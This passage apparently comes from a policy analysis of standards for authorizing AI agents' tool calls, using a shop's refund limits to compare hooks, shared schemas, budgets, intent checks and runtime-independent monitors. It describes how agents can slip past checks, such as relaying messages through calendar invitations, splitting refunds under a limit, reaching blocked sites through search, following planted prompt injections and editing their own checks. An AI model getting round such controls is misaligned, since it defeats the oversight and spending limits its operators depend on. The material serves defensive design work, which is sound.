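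The preference for setting outcomes predates AI agents. Article 2.8 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to write technical regulations, wherever appropriate, "in terms of performance rather than design or descriptive characteristics". For example, a design rule for a fire door might require steel of a certain thickness, while a performance rule might require the door to hold back a fire for an hour, so a manufacturer could use a better material.

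Article 2.8 covers only compulsory rules, so it doesn't apply to NIST's voluntary guidance. But under the agreement's code of good practice, standards bodies should follow the same principle in voluntary standards.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget asks US agencies to prefer performance standards where these can reasonably replace prescriptive ones. This guidance is in Circular A-119, which covers how agencies use standards developed by the private sector. The circular defines a performance standard as one that states the required results and the criteria for verifying them, but not the methods for achieving them.

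That definition supports the outcomes position less than its supporters might expect. "The agent must be secure" wouldn't qualify, because a tester couldn't verify it. Under the circular, a performance standard may also define interface and interchangeability characteristics. A standard for how a plug fits a socket can therefore be a performance standard, as long as it doesn't prescribe the design of the rest of the appliance.

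By that test, AuthZEN is arguably already a performance standard, since it defines the authorization request and response but not the software that sends or answers them. A rule that every runtime must pause at Microsoft's eight interception points looks more like a design requirement, because it dictates part of how the runtime works. The general principle is therefore a stronger objection to mandatory checkpoints than to a common request and response.

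TechNet and CCIA both cite aviation as a precedent. TechNet says regulators moved from restrictive, one-size-fits-all waivers to rules based on an operation's complexity and demonstrated safety, and that this gave companies room to innovate in aircraft design and autonomy. The comparison is useful, but regulators have established flight tests for aircraft, whereas Anthropic says there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving.

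### Agents that keep changing shape

Anthropic's main argument against prescribing designs is that nobody yet knows which kind of agent will work best or be easiest to secure. Its own products include assistants that run code, agents that browse the web, coding agents, systems of several agents working in parallel, and kits that other developers use to build agents. These products differ in what they can access and how closely a user watches them.

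An early standard built around LangChain's older callback, `on_tool_start`, would have locked in a weaker check than the newer `wrap_tool_call` provides.

Human approval is changing too. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They intervene when something needs redirecting instead of reviewing each step in advance. A standard that required a person to approve every consequential tool call would suit new users but might lead experienced ones to click "allow" by reflex. Anthropic expects oversight to move towards reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions, though it would keep approval of single actions where that still helps.

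A rule about results can survive such changes. If the shop replaces its refund agent with one that operates a web browser, a hook no longer has a call to `issue_refund` to inspect, but the rule against unapproved refunds over 100 dollars still applies.

The rule also covers routes that a hook's designer didn't think of. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent without access to email relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. A hook on the email tool would not run, but a rule against contacting outsiders would still apply if the recipient were an outsider. Someone would have to notice the breach, though.

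Supporters of a common interface can reply that some parts of agents change more slowly than others. For example, several runtimes already pause before a tool call, and AuthZEN's four fields describe access requests in general, regardless of how an agent works. A standard limited to these stable parts would fix much less of an agent's design than one that also covered planning, memory and human approval.

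Standards can also change. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, agrees that static frameworks will fall behind but concludes that standards bodies should start early and revise often. MCP had gone through several versions by July 2026 without losing its users.

However, revision may be harder once NIST has endorsed an interface. Wallsten and Oh Lam argue that voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in practice. Courts may treat a NIST standard as the benchmark for reasonable care, federal agencies may write it into contracts, and insurers may ask about it before they offer coverage. A poor choice of interface would then be expensive to undo, and the company whose design NIST chose would have a lasting advantage over everyone who had to build to it.

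Outcome rules avoid picking a winner in this way, but they may not be cheaper for small companies. Wallsten and Oh Lam count ACT, a trade group for app developers, as the only filer to raise this directly. ACT warned that guidance written with the largest cloud companies in mind could shut small developers out. If a standard states only the result, a two-person framework project has to design its own mechanism and prove that it works. A free adapter with a published conformance test could well cost the project less.

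### Protections that only one product has

A common minimum could also discourage protections that don't fit it. In Claude Code's read-only Plan Mode, for example, the agent studies the code, asks questions and presents a plan, so the user can judge the whole approach before any file changes. An interface that returns a verdict on one tool call at a time has no obvious way to handle a plan.

The same is true of questions the model asks. Anthropic reports that Claude asks for clarification on 16.4% of turns in the most complex tasks, more than twice the rate in the simplest. Asking could prevent mistakes like one the company describes, in which a user tells an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person", meaning only the emails that meet both conditions, and the agent deletes every email that meets either. A hook would treat the deletion as permitted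 under either reading.

If buyers start asking only whether a product conforms to the common interface, framework makers will have less reason to invest in features like these. The shop also can't rely on Strands Agents' `guide` verdict in rules that have to work on all five of its frameworks, because `guide` has no exact counterpart among Microsoft's five verdicts.

But a shared interface can set a minimum and still let frameworks add their own protections. Claude Code could keep Plan Mode and still send a standard authorization request before each tool call, and the Agent Control Standard already has optional profiles for features that only some runtimes support. Anthropic gives no example of a shared interface that caused a company to drop a protection. The argument is persuasive against an interface that replaces a framework's own controls, but much less so against one that works alongside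 them.

The case for setting outcomes is more persuasive when another protection can take the place of the hook. Anthropic points out that a model that falls for a planted instruction does little damage in a tight sandbox, but may do a lot if it has wide access to files and stored credentials. A rule requiring a certain hook in every runtime would treat both agents alike, whereas a rule about results could let the makers of the sandboxed agent rely on the sandbox and skip a check that adds little.

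### Testing a result without a common interface

A standard that sets outcomes works only if someone can check them, and several filers who favour this approach concede that checking is difficult. CCIA calls the lack of standardized testing a significant barrier to adoption. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for the leading AI developers, describes agents as hard to evaluate for security flaws. Anthropic adds that existing benchmarks tend to test models in isolation, against synthetic attacks. Realistic assessments need custom engineering each time, so companies rarely do them, and the results are hard to compare.

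A tester can check some requirements without a common interface, though. The tester can connect each of the shop's five agents to a fake payment service, try to obtain a 5,000-dollar refund, and see whether the service receives the request. The same test works on every framework because it checks only what reaches the payment service. TechNet and CCIA both recommend open tools for this kind of testing, such as Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework, which would in effect standardize the test rather than the product.

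Other requirements force the tester to look inside:

| Required result | How to test it | What the tester has to know about the framework |
|---|---|---|
| No refund over 100 dollars without approval | Try to get one and watch the fake payment service | Very little |
| The limit holds when the check crashes | Crash the check and try again | Which component makes the check and how to crash it |
| The agent has only the access it needs | List its credentials and try to use each one | Where it keeps them and what its job requires |
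| The log is complete | Compare it with the fake service's own records | Where the log is and what its fields mean |

The second row matters because an outside test of ordinary refunds would give Docker and Claude Code the same score, even though they treat a crashed hook differently.

Attack tests also leave a lot of uncertainty. If a tester makes 300 attempts to get a large refund and all of them fail, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 1%, assuming the attempts are independent and typical of real attacks. (The chance of 300 straight failures at a 1% success rate is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%.) Real attackers also adapt, so assuming the attempts are typical is generous. A reviewer who can read a fixed rule that compares the refund amount with 100, and confirm that every refund passes through it, learns more than they could from any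 number of failed attacks. But confirming this takes knowledge of the particular framework, and a common interface would reduce how much the reviewer needs to know.

Auditors have the same difficulty after the fact. With five frameworks, an auditor may face five kinds of log and five definitions of "denied". TechNet itself warns that without standardized approaches to agent identity, companies will have inconsistent audits and slower incident response, and it asks for research on standard log formats for tool use. The bank groups want NIST to publish examples of how to validate a control, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

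The case for setting outcomes is therefore more credible with a common test and a common record format than with no shared formats. A standards body could require every runtime to pass the fake-payment test and record its refusals in one format, and still let LangChain and Dapr decide how their hooks work. Framework makers would lose some of the freedom they want, but much less than they would under a common checkpoint.

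### The survey about abandoned frameworks

Another reply to the outcomes position is that developers don't trust the authorization their frameworks provide. Uchibeke cites a survey figure of 27.2% of engineering teams abandoning their framework's authorization, which seems to support this. If that were right, leaving the mechanism to framework makers would mean relying on something that over a quarter of teams had already rejected.

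Uchibeke cites *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, a survey report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing connections between programs. Intelligibberish's February account of the survey, *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026), words the finding differently. It says that 27.2% "have resorted to custom, hardcoded authorization logic", and lists this beside the 45.6% who depend on shared keys when their agents authenticate to each other.

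Going by that wording, the teams use hardcoded logic, but they may never have used a framework's authorization. Some may have written their own code from the start, and others may have had a framework that offered nothing suitable. The claim that they "abandoned" anything seems to be Uchibeke's interpretation.

The survey also warrants caution. Gravitee publicized it when it announced its own AI gateway, a product that addresses the problems the survey describes. According to the press release that CIO Dive (2026) carried, 88% of firms had an agent-related security or privacy incident in the past year, but that headline figure includes firms that only suspected one.

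About a quarter of the surveyed teams seem to write authorization rules directly into their code. This is some evidence that existing mechanisms don't meet every need, but it doesn't show that a common interface would serve those teams better than improved private hooks.

Hardcoded logic could also pass a results standard. Ten lines of code that compare a refund with a 100-dollar limit might pass every test in the table. But if the shop later lowers the limit to 80 dollars, one of five teams might forget to update its copy. The continuous evaluation that TechNet recommends instead of a single assessment would catch the mistake, provided the shop retests all five agents after every change to the rule.

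## Whether one action schema can mean the same thing everywhere

If the shop wants one refund rule for five agents, every framework has to describe a refund in a form to which the rule can be applied correctly. An action schema is an agreed format for describing who acts, what they do, to what, with which values and in what circumstances. A common checkpoint needs one, and so does AuthZEN, because each company decides what goes in AuthZEN's four fields. A results standard would also benefit from one for its audit logs.

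Software can easily standardize the spelling and order of the fields, but agreeing on what the values mean is much harder. An authorization decision can also depend on information outside the action, such as the day's earlier refunds.

### Rewriting an action into one form

Two frameworks may list a refund's fields in a different order, or one may write "production" where another writes "prod". Canonicalization rewrites such variants into one identical form so that software can compare them. In January, Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, described a system that makes this the basis of authorization. It handles each tool call as follows:

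1. It extracts the facts that affect execution and discards the model's explanation.
2. It fills in defaults, replaces synonyms with one agreed word and puts the fields in a fixed order.
3. It computes a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes.
4. It applies the policy to the canonical form. If the policy permits the action, it issues a signed permit for that hash.

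The tool runs only if it receives a permit whose hash matches the action. Suppose a supervisor approves 50 dollars on order 8812 and a fault changes the amount to 5,000 before the call reaches the payment service. The altered call has a different hash, so the permit doesn't cover it. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 attempts to use an old permit for a different action failed.

Fatmi also ran a determinism test in which 10,000 runs produced a single hash. This shows that the software is consistent, but not that it groups the right actions together, because a program that gave every action the same hash would also pass.

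In one example, Fatmi treats three requests as identical: "Deploy the payments service to production", a call to `deploy` with the environment `prod`, and a call to `release` with the environment `production`. Somebody has to decide that "deploy" and "release" are synonyms. Many software teams use "deploy" for putting new code on the servers and "release" for turning it on for customers. A company that allows its agent to deploy but not to release couldn't express that rule once both requests were rewritten as the same action.

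Authorization can be deterministic without canonicalization, though Fatmi argues that it can't. Ten lines of code that compare the raw amount with 100 will always return the same result for the same raw call. Canonicalization also makes the result the same for different descriptions of the same action.

### When a trailing space matters

In another of Fatmi's examples, an agent sends an email whose body is "ok" followed by a space. The canonical form drops the space, so this email gets the same hash as one without it. It also drops an extra field whose value is null.

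That is harmless for a two-letter email, but it would be less safe in a password, where a trailing space is a real character, or in Markdown, a text format in which two spaces at the end of a line create a line break. A null value isn't always empty either, because some web services treat it as an instruction to delete the existing value.

The risk also depends on whether the tool runs the canonical version or the original. The tool does exactly what the policy approved if it runs the canonical version, but if it runs the original, the permit covers details that were never checked. Fatmi's control loop forwards the canonical version, which is the safer design.

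*The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026) makes the opposite choice. Schrock submitted it to the IETF in July as an individual draft, and the IETF has not adopted it. The identifier's hash covers every character of every field, so "1.50" and "1.5" count as different actions. The sender must put the values into their agreed form before computing the hash, and nobody may reformat them afterwards.

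| Two versions of an action | Faramesh | Canonical Action Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The same fields in a different order | Same hash | Same hash |
| An email body with and without a trailing space | Same hash | Different hashes |
| With and without an extra field containing null | Same hash | Different hashes |
| "prod" and "production" | Same hash | Different, unless the sender corrects it first |

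For permits, strict comparison is safer, because a false mismatch means the shop needs another approval, while a false match could let a different action run. But strict comparison can miss duplicates. If an agent retries a refund and writes "50.0" instead of "50.00", the comparison treats it as a new refund, and the shop may pay twice.

The loose approach can make the reverse mistake of treating two separate actions as one. Fatmi sent a million copies of one request from 64 parallel workers, and the action never ran twice. But suppose order 8812 contained two lamps at 50 dollars each, and the customer returns one on Monday and the other on Thursday. If nothing in the description distinguishes the lamps, the system would block Thursday's refund as a duplicate unless the shop's policy permits repeats. Schrock's sample definition of a payment avoids this by requiring a separate identifier for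 each payment instruction.

Schrock also points out that a hash can look more informative than it is. For example, a hash of `{"action": "wire"}` does not commit to an amount, currency or recipient. Each type of action therefore has a list of required fields, and software must refuse to produce an identifier if any are missing.

### When 5000 means 50 dollars

Suppose the shop's security team sets one limit of 10,000 for all five agents, meaning 10,000 cents, or 100 dollars. One payment tool counts in cents and another in dollars, and neither includes the unit in its call. A third tool counts in millionths of a cent, a unit that the open-source project runcycles uses in examples for Cycles, a protocol for controlling what agents spend.

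| What the tool counts in | Number for a 50-dollar refund | Number for a 5,000-dollar refund |
|---|---|---|
| Cents | 5,000 (passes) | 500,000 (blocked) |
| Dollars | 50 (passes) | 5,000 (passes) |
| Millionths of a cent | 5,000,000,000 (blocked) | 500,000,000,000 (blocked) |

The tool that counts in tiny fractions of a cent fails safely, because it can't refund even one cent and somebody will complain within the hour. With the tool that counts in dollars, every ordinary refund goes through, so the shop learns of the problem only when an agent pays out 5,000 dollars.

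Canonicalization doesn't help, because "5000" is already in its simplest form in both tools. A hash would protect the wrong amount from tampering just as well as the right one.

The obvious remedy is to include the unit in the description, and recent proposals do this in different ways. Schrock requires a currency code beside the amount and writes amounts as text, because programming languages can round decimal numbers differently. Saha (2026), in *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)*, another individual IETF draft, also writes money as text, such as "12.50", but the examples put the currency in the field's name, as in `amount_eur`. In September, Saha restated the rule about text because an implementation that appeared to conform had got it wrong.

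Translating between formats creates another chance for error. Schrock lets companies write mapping profiles that copy fields from one format into another, but the current version doesn't convert units or currencies. A careless author might copy "5000" from a format that counts in cents into a field that everyone else reads as dollars, rather than leaving that format unmapped. If the other fields matched, a 50-dollar refund and a 5,000-dollar refund would then get the same identifier. Schrock acknowledges that the software can check whether a profile fills every required field, but not whether its author understood the original format.

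"Refund" is harder to standardize than a unit such as dollars, because its meaning isn't fixed. An agent can also compensate a customer by issuing store credit, sending a replacement lamp or cancelling a payment before it settles. If the policy mentions only `issue_refund`, an agent that has reached the refund limit can give the rest as store credit. Whether that is a loophole or good service is a business decision, and two shops could reasonably disagree.

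### Refunds with no amount field

Many agents can also run shell commands, and a shell tool typically takes one argument, the command itself. An agent with access to the payment company's command-line program could issue the refund in either of these ways:

```
pay refund 8812 --amount 5000
python fix_order.py 8812
```

A checker built to parse `pay` commands could find the amount, though it would still need the unit. The Python command contains no amount, because the number is inside the script or perhaps in a database the script reads. A checker could inspect simple scripts, but no program can determine in every case what another program will do.

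A browser agent gives the checker even less information, because it outputs a click at a certain position on a page. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) explains that rules about clicks don't work because the same position on the screen may open an email on one page and delete it on another. Blocking particular routes doesn't work well either. When the researchers stopped an agent from going directly to a website, it found the site through a search engine and clicked on the result.

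Their solution is to check the web request that follows the click, because a click that changes anything on the website's server has to send one. For each website, a file called an agent sitemap names the requests that matter. On Amazon, for instance, a certain request to the checkout address is named `PlaceOrder`, and a policy can then allow `PlaceOrder` only for totals up to $50.

But Amazon's order request doesn't include the total. CeLLMate reads it from the checkout page and saves it, since that page is gone by the time the browser sends the order. The saved total can be wrong if the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page shows the new total, so the researchers slow the agent down to give the page time to update. A redesign of the page can also break the instruction for finding the total.

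CeLLMate blocked the prompt injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and increased running time by 7.25% to 15%. This is good evidence that software can recover meaningful actions from clicks. But Meng and colleagues mapped 51 of GitLab's project functions by hand to test the method on that one website. Action names are also unique only within each site, so a rule about `PlaceOrder` at one shop won't apply at another that calls the same step `SubmitPurchase`.

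### Hundreds of thousands of tools

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) counted 177,436 tools on public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. Cohere's *Automation’s Early Footprint* (2026) covers a larger collection, with 696,291 tools on 123,069 servers by May. Neither count includes the private tools that companies build for their own systems.

Mapping every tool in the larger collection to a shared schema would take about 58 working years at ten minutes per tool. An industry could do that once, but the mappings would need constant updating because tool makers change their tools and publish new ones. AI could draft many of the mappings, as it already helps write the tools. The share of new MCP servers that show signs of AI assistance rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, according to Stein. A person should still check any mapping that involves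 money.

The tools also divide work into pieces of very different sizes. Cohere compared them with an official US list of occupational tasks and found that only 2.6% carry out a listed task from start to finish. It sorted the work done by the others into 1,136 categories. In 693 of these, the tools do a fragment of a listed task, and in another 411 they span several tasks. Refund tools might vary in the same way. One shop might use a single tool that looks up the order, calculates the amount and pays it in one call, while another uses three separate tools. A schema would have to specify the point at which the "refund" takes place.

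These counts overstate the problem in one respect. Most tools don't need a shared definition, because a mistake with them does little harm. Stein finds that most tools that change something support medium-stakes work such as editing files, although financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. The trend towards general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer, is more worrying for a common schema, because it is hardest to tell from their calls what will happen. These tools are the main reason that the share of use going to tools that act, rather than read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months.

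### Twenty small refunds

Suppose the shop adds a daily cap of 500 dollars. An agent issues twenty refunds of 50 dollars each, 1,000 dollars in total. Every refund is under the 100-dollar limit, so a check that evaluates each call separately approves all twenty. Meng and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent gets around a 50-dollar limit by checking out two carts at 49 dollars each. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions as one of the two main gaps in existing systems.

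The runtime could include the day's total in each request, since Microsoft's snapshot and AuthZEN's context field can both hold it. This works for one agent that makes one call at a time, but it can fail with several agents. If the shop has refunded 450 dollars and two agents each request 50 at the same moment, both requests show a total of 450, both pass, and the shop has then refunded 550.

Saha's protocol prevents this by having the decision point keep the budget and reserve money before it answers. The two requests would go like this:

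1. Each agent's enforcement point sends a request with a unique number, the action, its arguments and its cost.
2. The decision point takes agent A's request, checks every budget that applies, reserves 50 dollars, records the decision and returns a permit.
3. It then takes agent B's request, finds that all 500 dollars are spent or reserved, and returns `deny` with the reason `budget_exhausted`.
4. Agent A's enforcement point issues the refund and reports what happened.

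If the shop also has a weekly cap, the decision point must check both caps before it reserves anything. Otherwise, a refund that failed the weekly check could still use up part of the daily budget.

Reservations can tie up money that is never spent. If agent A's runtime crashes before it issues the refund, the 50 dollars stay reserved. An attacker could exploit this by requesting permits all morning and never using them, which would leave no budget for real customers. Saha therefore recommends a deadline on each permit that reserves money. If the deadline passes without a report, the decision point has to cancel the permit, release the money and log that it did so.

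A crash just after the runtime sends the refund is worse, because the runtime can't determine whether the payment service received it. Saha forbids a retry unless the runtime can establish that no money moved. Otherwise, the runtime should report a timeout and leave a person or the payment service to resolve the uncertainty. The payment service can help by accepting a reference number derived from the permit and ignoring a second request with the same number.

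Some evidence suggests that the design is practical. According to Saha's August revision, the protocol's reference software, onedoor, works with five enforcement points, including one for MCP and one that uses LangChain's `wrap_tool_call`. However, one of the two experimental enforcement points breaks the protocol by reporting the outcome as soon as it gets the permit, before the action happens. Other designers have reached similar conclusions. runcycles also reserves money first and settles the amount afterwards, and Schrock (2026) argues in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* that a signed token alone can't enforce a budget shared by several copies of a service.

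A shared budget makes agreement on meaning more important. The 500-dollar cap covers all five frameworks only if each one reports its refunds to the same decision point and in the same currency. Saha allows budgets in any unit, but the field for an action's cost is called `cost_eur`. The shop would also have to decide whether store credit counts towards the cap and make sure every tool that issues it draws on the same budget. If all the money goes through one payment company, a daily limit set there is simpler and covers all five frameworks without any schema.

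### What the user asked for

A refund can be within every limit and still be wrong, as when the customer only asked when their lamp would arrive. According to *Verifiable Agent Protocol (VAP)* (2026), an Internet-Draft from June, an MCP request includes the tool's name and arguments, and perhaps the caller's identity and permissions, but no purpose that a machine could verify.

The model could generate a statement of its purpose. Saha's protocol requires one but treats it only as evidence for later. The decision point may not base its answer on the statement, which avoids the risk of trusting a misled model's explanation.

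Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, take the purpose from the user's message instead. Their system turns the message into a short-lived certificate that lists what the request justifies. It hides tools the request doesn't need and compares each proposed call with the certificate. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50 and the model proposes 2350, the system refuses or asks for clarification. Text in attachments, web pages and tool results can't add anything to the certificate, so an instruction planted in a document gains no authority.

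The researchers first tested the system on 176 artificial tasks with reference certificates. Their combined measure of unsafe exposure fell from 1 to 0. They then ran 306 end-to-end trials with language models, and no unsafe action ran to completion. However, the system still accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts, at rates between 9% and 27% across the model runs. A stricter procedure removed these drafts but also substantially reduced useful work. Zhu and Wang conclude that the precision of the certificates is the main remaining bottleneck.

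This is promising for an employee who asks an assistant to do a specific job. It helps less in the shop, where a customer makes the request. A dishonest customer can ask for 5,000 dollars, and the certificate would match the harmful call. Zhu and Wang address this by letting a certificate narrow the existing rules but never widen them, so the 100-dollar limit would still apply.

The check also doesn't remove the need for shared units. If the customer asks for a refund of 50 dollars and the tool takes amounts in cents, the correct call contains 5000. The software must treat these as the same amount, or it will refuse a legitimate refund.

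### Answers that don't translate

Even if two systems agree on what the action is, they may not allow the same answers. Microsoft's specification includes `warn` and `transform`, the Agent Control Standard includes `modify` and `ask`, and Faramesh has only permit, defer and deny. AuthZEN's final standard allows only yes or no. The table shows what happens to the shop's refunds if an adapter must reduce a richer answer to yes or no.

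| Intended answer | If it becomes "yes" | If it becomes "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce 5,000 dollars to 100 | The customer receives 5,000 dollars | The customer receives nothing |
| Ask a supervisor about 300 dollars | The refund goes out without approval | The customer hears "no", though the supervisor might have agreed |
| Allow 50 dollars, but warn the security team | The refund goes out and nobody sees the warning | A permitted refund fails |

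"No" is the safer translation for the first two rows, and "yes" is usually better for a warning. A standard could require these translations, and a conformance test could check for them. Otherwise, each adapter's author has to choose.

A plain "no" can also mislead the agent. If the correct answer to a 300-dollar refund is "wait for a supervisor" and the agent receives only "no", it may look for another way to satisfy the customer. Three refunds of 100 dollars would each fall under the limit, and the supervisor would never hear about them. A daily cap of 500 dollars wouldn't stop this.

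Changing the amount in an action changes its hash, so a permit issued for the original amount no longer matches. For example, if a supervisor approves a refund of 150 dollars and a later check reduces it to 100, the permit doesn't cover the smaller refund. The cautious course under AuthZEN, answering "no" and suggesting the smaller amount, also avoids this problem because the agent then proposes the smaller refund as a new action.

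Saha defines six verdicts but lets a minimal enforcement point support only `permit` and `deny`. Such an enforcement point must refuse to act on `propose`, the verdict that calls for human approval. This is safe, but the decision point has already created an approval request, so a supervisor may approve a refund that the runtime has dropped. Another verdict, `replay`, means that the decision point has already answered this request and the tool must not act again. If an adapter turned `replay` into "yes" because the original answer was a permit, the shop could pay the refund twice.

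Some answers have no close equivalent. Zhu and Wang's system can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and Strands Agents' `guide` verdict can send advice back to the model. Reducing either to "no" protects the shop's money, but the agent loses information it needs to do the job properly.

### Ways to reach partial agreement

One remedy is to standardize a small core and let companies extend it. The core could contain the fields that almost every action has and the verdicts "allow" and "deny". The designers would have to specify what software does with an extension it doesn't recognize. Saha lets software ignore unknown fields but requires it to refuse when it meets an unknown verdict or condition. Refusing unknown verdicts is a good rule, but ignoring unknown fields could be dangerous when a field gives the units. If a tool adds the field `unit: dollars` and the decision point ignores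 it and assumes cents, the 5,000-dollar refund passes again. Any field that changes the meaning of another therefore has to be in the core or be marked so that software refuses the call if it doesn't understand the field.

Shared vocabularies for particular fields look more promising than one vocabulary for everything. Payments are the best candidate, because banks and shops already use standard currency codes and a payment has few important details. Schrock's `payment.release.1` requires an amount, a currency, a recipient's account and an instruction number, and Uchibeke's policy packs apply a similar idea to refunds and other actions. A few more vocabularies, for deleting data, changing permissions and sending messages outside the company, could cover many of the actions companies most want to control. They wouldn't help with a shell command until other software had worked out which of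 these actions the command performs.

A public registry would stop two groups from using the same name for different things. Saha asks the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which keeps the official lists of names used in internet protocols, to register verdicts, reasons and conditions, but leaves the names of actions to each company. Schrock proposes to register actions but not verdicts. A company that uses five frameworks needs both to be registered. Schrock would also freeze each definition once it is active, so that a change to the payment fields creates `payment.release.2` and old records keep their meaning. But a registry can't make tool makers choose the correct entry. If a tool labels its store credit as a refund, every policy that relies on the label will still treat the credit as a refund.

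The last remedy is to have a service's operators explain what its actions mean. COAZ does this for MCP tools, and ceLLMate's sitemaps do it for websites. In *The Agent Action Control Manifest* (Schrock, 2026), a service publishes one file that names its consequential actions and lists the facts that an approval must match. The same entry covers a refund whether it arrives as a tool call, an ordinary web request or a message from another agent. The payment company has to take the amount from its own records, not the agent's description, so an approval for 50 dollars can't cover a refund of 5,000.

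This remedy deals with more of the difficulties than the others do. The payment company knows whether its system counts in cents, and it receives the refund request even if the agent used a script or clicked a button. It can't know why the agent acted, or how much the shop has refunded through a competitor. Service owners' incentives are also uncertain. Meng and colleagues expect website owners to write sitemaps to protect their users, which is plausible for a bank but less so for a small website that earns nothing from agents. Volunteers or security companies could write the missing files, as volunteers already do for ad blockers, but they would have to notice every change to a service they don't control.

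If nobody has described a service's actions, a shop shouldn't rely on a schema to interpret its agent's shell commands. It can keep the refund credential off the machine where those commands run, so the agent can issue refunds only through a tool whose fields the shop understands.

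## Whether a common check holds when the runtime cannot be trusted

That precaution works because it leaves the agent only one way to reach the money. A shared message format can't do this by itself. It gives the shop a single refund rule to maintain, but makes the shop safer only if the runtime submits every refund to the check, describes it accurately and follows the decision.

Ordinary mistakes can make a runtime untrustworthy. A developer may add a second payment tool and forget to connect it to the hook, or an adapter may drop a field after a framework update. More seriously, a coding agent may be able to change files on the machine where its own checks run, and an agent on another company's servers is entirely outside the shop's control.

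### Every access, and the true facts

The first condition is that every access to a protected resource must pass through the check that governs it, which security engineers call complete mediation. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes this principle from Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) and adds that mediation is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Isolating the agent can ensure this. A component that checks every access is called a reference monitor.

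Complete mediation isn't enough if the checks use wrong facts. The decision software in Agent Governance Toolkit is stateless and relies entirely on the host's snapshot, so several faults in the host can defeat a sound policy.

| Fault in the runtime | Verdict | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It never submits a 5,000-dollar refund | None | The refund goes out |
| It names the wrong customer in the snapshot | `allow` | The agent refunds someone else's order |
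| It labels a confidential document "public" | `allow` | The agent posts the document to Slack |
| It receives `deny` and runs the tool anyway | `deny` | The refund goes out |

In the second and third rows, the verdict follows correctly from the snapshot but is wrong because the snapshot doesn't match the actual situation. Failing closed doesn't help, because no error occurs to trigger it.

Even when the decision software is proved correct, the check still depends on the runtime around it. *Agenra* (2026) describes a decision core with properties proved in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The system's guarantees still depend on the Python code that passes calls to the core, the declarations of where data came from and the behaviour of the tools. The system can confirm that a supervisor's approval exists, but not that the supervisor judged correctly.

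*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves that a monitor can keep an agent within a contract however the language model behaves. The proof assumes that the monitor intercepts the agent's effects and extracts the right events from them. The result is useful because ordinary software is easier to inspect than a model, but someone still has to inspect that software.

Part of that inspection can be counting the paths from agent to system and how many of them are mediated. *Governed MCP* (2026) first claimed that a system had 123 such paths, all mediated. Its author withdrew the claim after a later test of the running system found 59 reachable paths, 43 of them mediated. According to the author, all calls that agents make to functions and MCP tools are still mediated, but six lower-level paths lack a check. A buyer could ask any vendor for a list of the reachable paths in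 its running system, showing which are mediated.

### Four places to build the check

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) presents an open specification that assumes the runtime may be compromised. It treats the model, the agent framework, tool outputs and the agent's memory as untrusted, but assumes that the checking system, the policies, and the underlying operating system, network and hardware can be trusted. Errico describes four architectures.

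| Architecture | What it can observe | What it misses | What the shop has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway | Calls over a protocol such as MCP, with their arguments | Calls by other routes; the user's original request, unless the runtime passes it on | The network settings that send all tool traffic through the gateway |
| Code inside the framework | The user's request, the conversation, the agent's memory and the call | Tools that developers haven't connected to it | The integration, and the runtime around it |
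| Operating-system monitoring | Network connections, file access and new processes | What those events mean; the contents of encrypted traffic | The operating system's kernel |
| Vendor integration | Whatever the vendor's hook supplies | Whatever the vendor leaves out | The vendor |

A gateway can compare a refund of 5,000 with the shop's limit of 100. But it needs the original request to check whether the customer asked for a refund at all, and it may have to rely on the runtime to report that request accurately.

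Checking code inside the framework has the most context, but it runs in a layer that Errico's threat model classes as untrusted. Errico acknowledges a higher risk of bypass there than at a gateway. Putting the check there is still defensible for some agents, such as one with three fixed tools, because planted text changes what the model proposes but the agent cannot change the code that checks the proposal. This argument is much weaker for an agent that can run arbitrary commands on the same machine.

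Operating-system monitoring uses small programs inside the Linux kernel, and Errico rates it the hardest of the four to bypass. But it would record a refund only as an encrypted connection to the payment company, so a refund of $5,000 would look the same as one of $50. A product that relies on kernel monitoring alone therefore can't conform to AARM.

Vendor integration is for agents such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot, which run on the vendor's infrastructure. The vendor's hook has to call the customer's policy service and wait for an answer before any tool runs. Errico points out that vendors have little reason to build such hooks until customers demand them, and customers can't easily demand a particular hook without a standard to cite. With a common interface, customers could at least write the requirement into a contract, though the interface can't prove that the vendor calls the hook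 every time. If the vendor offers no hook, the customer can still check calls at the services it controls.

### What a conforming product has to do

AARM sets behaviour and doesn't yet define a message format. A product may call itself compliant only if it meets six compulsory requirements:

1. Intercept actions before they run, and have no mode that skips the policy check.
2. Keep a record of the session's earlier actions and the sensitivity of the data the agent has accessed.
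3. Judge each action against both fixed policy and what the user asked for.
4. Support five decisions: allow, deny, modify, ask a human, and defer until more information arrives.
5. Produce a signed receipt for every action, including the decision and the outcome.
6. Tie each action to the person, the service account, the agent, the session and their permissions.

Three further requirements are recommended: measuring drift from the user's request, exporting records to security tools, and issuing narrow credentials for each operation.

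The second requirement partly addresses the problem of bad snapshots. The system must assign the highest sensitivity to any data it can't classify, which guards against missing labels but not false ones.

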